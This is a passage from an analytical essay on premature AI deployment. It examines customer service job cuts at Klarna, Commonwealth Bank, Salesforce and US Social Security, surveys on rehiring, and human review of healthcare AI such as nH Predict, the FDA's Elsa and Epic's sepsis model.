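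It is also hard to say why the federal government changed its mind when it did. CMS said states had been clear about what they needed, but by then the states had been saying what they needed for more than a year. The announcement came two weeks after the court ruling and ten days after elections in which Democrats, who want to undo the requirement, won control of Congress.

Nebraska's losses can't be the result of the federal deadline, because the state had until January and chose to start in May. CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid* reports that many health policy analysts criticised that decision and feared that system glitches would cost people their coverage. The losses so far have come mainly from missing paperwork, which could happen even with software that works as designed.

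The grace period may allow a comparison that the accident studies lack, between organisations that faced the same promise but had different amounts of time to prepare. From January, Iowa and any other state that declines the delay will be removing people while others only practise. If wrongful removals turn out to be much rarer in the states that waited, once they begin enforcing the rule in July, the extra time probably helped. Researchers would have to allow for states choosing for themselves whether to wait, since those with the weakest systems have the most reason to do so. They would also need to find out how many of the people removed were eligible, which Nebraska's figures don't show.

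## Customer service: can a premature job cut be undone?

Defenders of early commitments can object that benefits agencies are an unfair test, because someone wrongly refused a benefit can't take the claim elsewhere. A bank or an online shop that annoys its customers soon finds out, and if it has cut too many customer service staff, it can hire some back. If rehiring is usually quick and cheap, a company risks little by cutting jobs before anyone has shown that its AI system can do the work.

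Some employers have tried to reverse premature job cuts in customer service. The cost, and who paid it, depended mainly on whether the staff had already left and whether customers could switch to another provider.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024 and announced that it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. These agents worked for outsourcing firms rather than for Klarna itself. Klarna calculated the chatbot's expected savings of $40 million by comparing its budget for those firms with what it now expected to pay them.

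The chatbot was already handling two-thirds of customer chats, and Siemiatkowski said Klarna had checked that the chatbot's mistakes were rarer and less serious than people's. But Klarna's claims then grew, and by February 2025 Siemiatkowski was saying that AI could already do every job that people do.

Three months later Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Klarna had taken on two freelance agents by then and still wasn't replacing employees who left.

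Siemiatkowski soon said that AI was often better at basic tasks, such as checking a payment, and skilled people were better at complex ones. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, writes that Klarna's automated phone menus and help pages had been weak before the chatbot arrived, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing those.

A company that looks only at average customer satisfaction can easily miss how much worse a chatbot does on complex questions than on simple ones. Suppose 80% of questions are simple, and a chatbot satisfies 95% of the customers who ask them but only 50% of those who ask complex ones. Its average satisfaction rate is 86%. Human agents who satisfy 84% of customers on both kinds look slightly worse, although they are far better at the complex questions.

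The chatbot's limits probably did little harm to most customers. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found that it recited Klarna's help documents and quickly passed Orosz on to a person, without inventing answers. A customer with a difficult question would have lost a few minutes. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Klarna said that customer satisfaction had not dropped.

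In November 2025 Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved a total of $60 million. Klarna's third-quarter costs for customer service and operations still rose 19%, from $42 million in 2024 to $50 million in 2025, Customer Experience Dive reports. But its active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%, and the higher total doesn't disprove the savings.

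Klarna could change direction cheaply because it had bought its customer service from other firms. It could order less in 2024 and recruit a few freelancers in 2025 without paying severance or persuading former employees to return. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that nobody at Klarna had lost a job. His statement doesn't cover the agents at the outsourcing firms, and nobody has published how many of them lost work.

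Klarna now also recruits enthusiastic customers as part-time agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company still expects to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, and that Siemiatkowski told a podcast it would do so without layoffs because about 20% of staff leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody (3,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,920). So it can keep hiring for some jobs and still meet the target, and if the AI performs worse than expected, it can replace more of the people who leave.

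### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, reversed its job cuts faster than Klarna did, but only after staff challenged them. In July 2025 it told 45 customer service workers that their jobs were no longer needed because it had introduced an AI voice bot to answer calls. According to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

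The staff who answered the phones disagreed. Their union, the Finance Sector Union, says in *WIN* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. When the bank would not disclose its call volumes, the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, shortly before the next hearing, the bank gave in.

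A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles in the bank, or leaving with a redundancy payment.

The bank didn't explain in its statement what it got wrong, but The Market Online reports that calls had risen when the bank expected them to fall. Both sides may have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 a week while the total still rises if customers have other reasons to phone. The union says management admitted that it hadn't properly considered that calls would keep increasing for several months. If so, the bot may have worked as planned while the forecast of demand was wrong. The backlog formula given earlier assumes a fixed number of contacts a day,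 which a real service can't rely on.

The claimed reduction also seems small for 45 jobs. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls per worker, or nine a day. If a worker normally handled 40 calls a day, the bot would have replaced only ten workers. The bank may have had other reasons for the remaining cuts, or its calls may have been unusually long. But anyone at the bank with the call records could have checked before the announcement whether the reduction was large enough to replace 45 workers.

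This case is the best support for the view that premature job cuts are easy to undo. The bank reversed the decision within about two months, and the workers could return to the same desks. The cut was also small, affecting 45 of about 2,400 contact centre staff. But the bank's own checks didn't find the mistake. The workers knew that calls were rising, and they had a union that could bring a case before a tribunal. Without the union or the tribunal, the 45 would probably have left, and the bank would have had to notice the problem from its overtime bills.

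The workers had still spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs. The union said some had worked at the bank for decades and were worried about paying their bills.

### How Salesforce kept its smaller support team

Salesforce, an American customer-management software company, made a much larger cut and has stood by it. In early 2025 it put its own AI system, Agentforce, on its customer help site. Later that year, chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Benioff said the AI and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations over the same period, with similar customer satisfaction (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*).

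Similar scores don't show that the AI does the job as well as people, since the AI and the staff may have answered different questions. If the AI handled mostly simple problems and passed on the hard ones, the staff earned similar scores for more difficult work.

Salesforce has since said that Agentforce has handled 2.6 million conversations and resolves 63% of them, which leaves about 960,000 that it didn't resolve. It may not have settled all of the other 1.6 million correctly, depending on what Salesforce counts as resolved. Support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. That is much less than the 44% fall in staff, although the 17% may cover months before many of those staff had left.

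What happened to the 4,000 is unclear. Salesforce Ben, a website that covers the company, notes that Benioff called the change a rebalancing and said many staff had moved to sales and other departments. Salesforce later said that it had redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers and left other roles unfilled. That would be less than a quarter of the 4,000, so most of the roles must have gone because people left or lost their jobs.

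The cut is easier to reverse if the engineers stay with the company in other roles. An engineer who moves to sales still knows the product and can come back to support during a crisis, while one who has left for another employer probably can't.

Some Salesforce executives have since become less confident in large language models. Holmes and McLaughlin first reported the change in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, saying that "we all had more confidence" a year earlier. Her reasons were that the models behave somewhat randomly and tend to ignore specific instructions. They also lose track of a task when customers ask distracting questions. Salesforce has responded by using more fixed rules in Agentforce and limiting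 generative AI in some uses.

In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce told Morgan that the reports oversimplify its approach. Adding rules to an AI system may be ordinary engineering, and doesn't mean the support team is now too small. But if Parulekar's description is accurate, Salesforce cut staff while relying on a version of the technology that it later judged less dependable than it had thought.

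Salesforce has neither announced a return to the old staffing level nor reported a crisis, which is some evidence that a large cut can last. But nearly all the figures come from Salesforce, which sells Agentforce to other companies and which Benioff describes as the product's first customer. Rehiring support staff would embarrass a company in that position, so its silence is weaker evidence than a bank's would be.

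An example from factory quality control, rather than customer service, shows why the size of a reversal is hard to judge from outside. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not performed as well as expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). Those it promoted already worked at Ford, so 350 is not the number of dismissed workers it took back. Ford also told Bussewitz that AI had been an important part of its improvements in quality.

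### Fewer staff at Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits, so people who can't get through to it have no competitor to call. In March 2025 its leaders set a goal of reducing its staff by 7,000, which they exceeded. The workforce fell from 57,384 in January 2025 to 49,880 a year later, a drop of 7,504, or 13%, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The think tank opposes the cuts, but it took these numbers from federal personnel data.

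The agency offered technology as only a partial substitute for those 7,000 people, apparently without first estimating how much work it could do. Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner after the goal was set, wanted the agency to be "digital first" and promised that greater efficiency would partly make up for the lost staff. CBPP writes that he has yet to explain how, and that the administration never fully gave its reasons for the cut. The agency's plan for 2026 listed "TBD" (to be determined) for many of its main customer service targets.

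The Social Security Administration had moved its national phone line to a new system in August 2024, before the cuts. The system included an AI chatbot that could answer 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before.

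Meanwhile, the number of employees available to answer the line had fallen by 13%, from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 people a day from its local offices to the phones, which more than replaced the losses. The average speed of answer, the agency's main public measure, improved from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

### Average speed of answer and real waits

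That measure is much shorter than the time most callers wait. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the agency offers to call people back. Anyone who accepts straight away counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. The inspector general's figures give all three waits:

| Month | Average speed of answer | Average wait on hold | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
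| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The yearly totals show how the calculation works. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and reached another 23.8 million people by calling them back. Those on hold waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Counting the callbacks as zero gives

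(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 = 16.6 minutes

This is close to the 15.9 minutes that the agency reported. The average callback took 109 minutes, and including that time gives

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1 = 95 minutes

Waiting 95 minutes for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting 95 minutes on hold, because callers can do something else in the meantime. But someone with an urgent question about a missing payment still waits that long for an answer.

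Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without any service, more than a quarter of the 93.5 million received. Some callers hung up and others got a busy message. In March 2025, 29% of calls seeking an employee got the busy message. These figures count calls, and the same person may have called many times.

*Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), a press release the Social Security Administration issued on the day of the audit, presents the findings as a vindication. The inspector general did find that the published figures were accurate and that the phone service had improved. But the press release describes the fall from 30 minutes to 7 as a reduction in "the average wait time", although the audit explains that the measure leaves out the wait for callbacks. Warren accused Bisignano of lying about the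 waits. In the summer of 2025 the agency had stopped publishing several other measures, including the wait for a callback. Bisignano told lawmakers that it did so to avoid discouraging people from calling.

In the press release, the agency also celebrates serving 65% more callers than the year before. The inspector general put the total at 68 million, which implies about 41 million in the previous year. Calls handled by automation rose by about 31 million, from roughly 3.6 million to 34.7 million, while the total rose by only 27 million. Employees therefore seem to have served about four million fewer callers, and automation seems to account for the whole increase. These figures are rough because the inspector general didn't check the earlier year's data, and until April 2025 the agency counted some automated calls more than once.

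Nobody knows how many of the 34.7 million got what they needed. The agency surveys people after they speak to an employee, and 87% of those who answered said it had resolved their problem on the first contact. It doesn't offer the survey to people who deal only with the automated service, but it counts their calls as served, much as a company may count a chatbot conversation as resolved because the customer left.

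### Did the staff cuts make the service worse?

The phone figures alone don't show that the job cuts lengthened waits. Waits peaked in January 2025, before the agency set its goal for job cuts, when a new law changing benefits for more than three million people brought a surge of calls. Between March and May, the number of staff on the phones fell by about 260, but the average time to answer a call still fell from 19.7 minutes to 11.6. Fewer people were calling by then, and the new phone system helped. Waits in September were much shorter than a year earlier on every measure for which the inspector general had figures.

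Any harm was more likely in the work that reassigned staff left behind. Employees from local offices do none of their usual work on days when they answer the national line. Agency managers told the inspector general that they had seen no major problems in the offices, but the inspector general didn't verify this in the audit. CBPP reports that some offices closed to visitors for hours and others for weeks or months. It also reports that in August 2025 more than half of people claiming retirement or survivors' benefits waited over a month for an appointment. The number of disability appeals awaiting a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026. The agency had lost 13% of the judges who decide these appeals.

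The agency, however, reports that visitors to its offices waited nearly 30% less time than the year before, and that its backlog of first-time disability claims had fallen by a third from its June 2024 peak. Both sets of figures may be right, because an agency can process first-time claims faster while its appeals backlog grows, and the average office wait leaves out people who never get an appointment.

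The agency also repeatedly moved staff from one queue to another. According to CBPP, it reassigned about 500 more local office staff to the phones in December 2025 and, a month later, 800 employees who process claims and other requests. Callers might then reach someone quickly but wait longer for their claims, because the people who would have processed them were answering phones.

### How often companies rehire

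These cases don't show how common reversals are, and surveys of the subject measure different things. The most quoted result comes from the recruitment firm Robert Half. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 hiring managers and says about 29% of companies had rehired for exactly the roles they had eliminated. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) appears to report the same finding more narrowly, saying that just under a third of US and Canadian managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI later hired for "the same or a similar position".

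If 500 of the 2,000 managers had cut a role because of AI, 29% of them would be 145 managers, not 580. A manager who cut ten roles and refilled one would count as having rehired, and so would one who hired someone at lower pay for a job that only resembled the old one. The finding is good evidence that companies miss some of the work they cut, but it doesn't show that they reversed 29% of the cuts.

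Axios' *“Boomerang” hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports that Visier, which sells software for analysing workforces, examined employment data for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. It found that employers rehired about 5.3% of the people they laid off. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but rose recently, and Visier couldn't tell why. The figure covers layoffs for every reason, so it can't show how often companies regret replacing people with AI.

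The two results are consistent. If a company lays off 100 people, takes back five of them and hires 20 new people for similar jobs, its manager could truthfully tell Robert Half that it had rehired, while Visier would record a rate of 5%.

Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, estimates that firms spend $1.27 for every $1 they save from layoffs, counting costs such as severance and unemployment insurance. But if the $1 is saved every year and the $1.27 is spent only once, the company still breaks even after about 15 months. A company that rehires within a year would pay the cost and lose most of the saving.

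Lucy Beaumont, a senior executive at the British recruitment-testing company SHL, told Bussewitz in October 2026 that many workers don't want to go back to a company that laid them off, and that those who might are asking for more money. Bussewitz's article gives no sample or survey question for these remarks.

Most of these firms sell recruitment, testing or planning services, and a company that believes it cut too many jobs is a likely customer. Their figures may still be accurate, but this is a reason to prefer Visier's records to survey answers about regret. Another reason for caution is that only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders in an October 2025 survey by Gartner, a research firm that also sells advice, had reduced staff because of AI. Gartner's much-quoted forecast that half of companies that cut customer service jobs will refill them under new names by 2027 can't be checked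 yet.

The true rate may also be getting harder to measure. Beaumont said that companies reverse such cuts quietly, and Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* reported in August 2026 that many executives no longer say AI is replacing people. If a company never blames AI for a layoff, nobody will recognise its later hiring as a reversal.

### What rehiring doesn't restore

An employer can usually get its headcount back. Commonwealth Bank apologised and restored the jobs, Klarna recruited freelancers, and Social Security took people from other work. Getting the same knowledge back is harder. Around 40% of the managers in Robert Half's survey said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, meaning what staff know about how an organisation works, much of it unwritten. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that organisations don't spend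 enough time finding out where people add value before they change the work.

At Social Security, a new claims representative typically needs two years to learn the job. Suppose an office loses 100 experienced people and immediately hires 100 beginners, who start at half the normal output and improve steadily to full output over two years. They average 75% over that time, so the office loses 50 worker-years of output (100 × 25% × 2) even though every position is filled. The real loss would be larger, because experienced colleagues have to stop their own work to train the beginners.

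The agency hired fewer than 100 people in 2025, compared with more than 5,000 in an average year. Reporting cited by CBPP suggests it aimed to add 1,000 in 2026, mostly in customer service. Employees moved to the phones received only a few hours of training, and many began by answering only the most basic questions.

Cutting jobs also damages trust between employer and staff, though the damage is hard to measure. Beaumont said that people who have lost their jobs to AI find it very difficult to trust the same employer again. A sensible worker who returns will ask for better pay or a contract that is expensive to break, as Holtom recommends, so the company may have to pay more for the same work. Colleagues who kept their jobs may also be less willing to share what they know with the team that is automating their work.

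How much customers lose depends on what they need help with. A Klarna customer who can't get a useful answer can complain, try again or use another company's credit. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, the customer lost money, which the airline could repay. It had to pay $880 after the customer pursued the claim, despite arguing that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers.

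Many of Social Security's callers could not recover their losses as easily. A widow who waits months for survivors' benefits may have fallen behind on the rent by the time the agency has trained enough staff to pay her. The agency also cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day, so a person who has waited all afternoon has to start again in the morning.

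## Healthcare: does human review make an immature system safe?

Insurers, hospitals and regulators often answer doubts about an AI system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Michigan's MiDAS could accuse people of fraud without anyone looking at the case, so adding a reviewer sounds like an obvious improvement. How much it helps depends on how many of the system's errors the reviewers catch:

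errors that reach people = cases × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

A system that handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong makes 500 errors. If reviewers catch 90% of those, 50 reach people. If they catch only 10%, 450 do, even though a person has approved every decision.

### What nH Predict forecasts

nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, which is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep more money when members use less care. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of them, bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal worth $2.5 billion. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer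 Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the tool for the health news site STAT. A naviHealth employee enters a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to eat or get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of six million patients. It then estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how many days they will stay in a nursing home, and the date they will leave.

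Several former employees told the reporters they found these forecasts useful for planning. But naviHealth had published no study of how accurate the forecasts were. Past stays are a poor guide to what patients need, because some people go home early when they can't afford to stay. Even an accurate forecast of the average stay doesn't show when a particular patient is well enough to leave.

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, was forecast to need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A naviHealth doctor had reviewed her case two days before the refusal and cited the forecast in concluding that she no longer qualified for care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and Walter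 had a different insurer, so her case is weak evidence about UnitedHealth's own practice.

### How a quota turns review into agreement

Former employees said the forecasts became targets after the takeover. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the forecast days. It cut the margin to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with forecasts totalling 100 days could stay no more than 101 days between them.

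One case manager had 27 patients. If the software had forecast 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the 1% margin would be 4.6 days. A single five-day extension would use up the margin for all 27 patients, unless others left early.

Managers would often miss such a target by chance alone. If the forecasts are right on average, but the time each patient needs varies around them with a standard deviation of six days, the total for 27 patients has a standard deviation of about 31 days (6 × √27), nearly seven times the margin. Under those assumptions, a manager who gave every patient exactly the right care would miss the 1% target about 44% of the time and the older 3% target about a third of the time.

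The surest way to meet the target is to refuse extensions to people who need longer while letting others leave early. The 2023 figures also included short stays, such as those of patients who got worse and quickly went back to hospital, so these stays could offset other patients' extensions.

Managers also had little time to build a case for keeping a patient in care. One manager with 27 patients had about 89 minutes for each in a 40-hour week, which had to cover meetings, phone calls and gathering records. That manager's list had recently grown to 40 patients, or an hour each.

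Some staff disagreed with the forecasts anyway. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that the company's doctors were ending payment for patients the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told the employees that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

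STAT interviewed only a handful of former employees. One of them, Amber Lynch, lost her job partly for missing the length-of-stay target, so she has reason to resent the company. The written targets are stronger evidence. UnitedHealth has disputed how it used them, but not that they existed.

A quota like this also makes it harder to find out whether the forecasts are any good. If managers hold stays to the forecast, most recorded stays will end about when the software predicted, whether or not the patients were ready to leave. If naviHealth adds those stays to its database, later forecasts will partly reflect the company's earlier refusals to pay.

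### UnitedHealth's denial

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not decide who gets care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the process as follows:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress and may approve further care but may not refuse it.
2. If the coordinator can't determine that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors.
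3. The doctor applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict.

Coordinators use the forecasts to plan for a patient's return home and to help choose when to review each case, though the company says they set the review dates using their own clinical judgment. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients.

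Even if this description is accurate, the forecast could still influence the result. A doctor who never opened the nH Predict report would still see the case on a date that the forecast helped to set, using a file prepared by a coordinator whose performance figures get worse if the patient stays. The doctor could correct for that only by reading the full notes instead of relying on the coordinator's summary.

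One training document advised case managers to answer nursing homes that objected to a discharge by pointing out that the forecast came from similar patients around the country, and by asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the aim was to get evidence from the nursing home. But the question makes the nursing home prove the forecast wrong, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

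Patients can appeal to more human reviewers, but these may not help in time. In 2020 nH Predict forecast a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, whose doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance company, stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast date. Both the insurer and an outside review organisation rejected her appeals. A judge overturned the decision in late November, after Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

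### The Senate inquiry's figures

Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two rivals, Humana and CVS. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the Democratic majority's staff, gives the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare at first refused:

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
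| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

These figures cover prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care before it begins, while the best-known complaints about nH Predict concern ending a stay early. The investigators did find a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 with notes describing how a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told them that the notes were wrong if they implied that the tool decided admissions. The company later said in a court filing that coordinators had not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023.

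The timing also makes it hard to blame the software alone. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work for its plans in July 2019, but the refusal rate for post-acute care was still only 10.9% in 2020, before rising to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. This fits the former employees' account that the tool stayed much the same but managers changed how they used it, although UnitedHealthcare also gave naviHealth more of the work in 2021.

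The documents show more directly how software can change what human reviewers decide. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Staff handled cases faster and refused more of them. An internal committee's minutes attribute the extra refusals to evidence that the original review had missed. That may be right, but refusals would also rise if reviewers simply accepted whatever the software pointed out. One way to find out would be to have other doctors decide the same cases without the software.

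The committee also considered a tool that points reviewers to important evidence in a patient's records. When members asked whether it might introduce bias, they learned that the reviewing doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. They also learned that the tool shortened each review by six to ten minutes. So the company was relying on reviewers to catch the tool's mistakes while counting their shorter reviews as a benefit.

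CVS's savings forecasts grew quickly once its AI system was in use. The company introduced the system in April 2021 to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, expecting to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The investigators found that CVS's refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of these requests that required authorization rose by 57.5%, while membership grew by about 40%.

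Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on an algorithm that ignores them. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that large insurers claimed to be reducing the burden of prior authorization. LeadingAge, a trade group for nursing homes and similar providers, reports in *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials* that federal inspectors had found that barriers to post-acute care persisted and sometimes grew worse.

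### The lawsuit over who decided

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the case is now about whether human review took place as promised. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, since UnitedHealthcare's policy documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. No court has yet ruled on whether they did.

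The 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict comes from the families' complaint. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that it is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Anywhere from none to all of the other 9,980 refusals could have been wrong, and the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than most.

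Industry-wide figures give a better minimum estimate of how often refusals are wrong. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed at least 9.6% of all their refusals. This shows that many bad decisions get past the first reviewers, though it isn't an error rate for nH Predict.

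The families may soon have better evidence. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, how its internal AI board oversaw nH Predict, and what savings on post-acute care it expected when it bought naviHealth. Those records could show whether executives promised savings first and then set the 1% target to deliver them. KFF Health News reports that naviHealth called its forecasts "estimates only" while advertising on its website that it could significantly reduce health plans' costs. That advertising suggests a motive but doesn't explain why managers chose the target.

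In August 2026 the families argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members had overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to reply that the courts can't reopen premiums filed with a regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

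### Elsa's false citations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relied on its staff to catch errors when it introduced Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. In April 2025 the agency began cutting about 3,500 jobs, though the government said it would spare the scientists who review drugs and medical devices. On 8 May the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, ordered every part of the agency to start using AI immediately and to finish the rollout by 30 June. The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June and said the rollout was ahead of schedule and under budget.

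In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had found Elsa citing nonexistent studies and misrepresenting real ones. Makary replied that nobody had to use it. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could invent information. In December 2025 the FDA said that more than 70% of its staff were using it voluntarily.

The employees described mistakes they had noticed, so CNN's report doesn't show that a false citation ever affected a decision about a drug. But checking for such mistakes can take as much time as the AI saves. If Elsa saves a scientist an hour by drafting a summary with 20 citations, and each citation takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes the full hour. The scientist saves time only by checking fewer citations, and an agency that has just lost thousands of staff has more reason to accept less checking.

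Makary had clearly committed to a deadline in advance, but the FDA launched the tool four weeks early, so it is hard to argue that the deadline forced the agency to release Elsa before its developers wanted to. The agency could have used those four weeks to measure how often Elsa cited a nonexistent source and how often FDA scientists noticed.

### The sepsis cases nobody reviewed

Reviewers can correct only the cases they see. The US company Epic, whose patient-record software many hospitals use, also supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor or nurse decided how to respond to each warning. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published the first large independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model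 in Hospitalized Patients*.

The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the warning level they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It detected 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Even a reviewer who correctly dismissed every false alarm would not have found the missed cases, because the model gave no warning to review.

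Staff would also have gained little from most of the correct warnings, because only 183 concerned patients whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics. That is one useful warning for every 38 stays flagged, and people who receive that many unhelpful alarms are likely to start ignoring them.

Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) studied the original model again and found that it performed much worse when predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis were left out. The model had been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions, such as the tests they ordered. A warning that a doctor took as a second opinion might therefore have been based on that doctor's own suspicion.

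Epic's sepsis model came with record software that hospitals already used, so it was easy to switch on, and STAT reported in 2021 that Epic gave hospitals financial rewards for adopting some of its features. Hospitals also had a good medical reason to want the model, since patients with sepsis do better with early treatment. No public evidence shows that hospitals adopted it to meet a promised saving, job cut or launch date. Premature deployment can evidently happen without such a commitment, when a product is convenient and buyers trust the supplier's own tests. Epic's published accuracy figures were considerably better than those from Michigan.

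### Review that worked in Swedish breast screening

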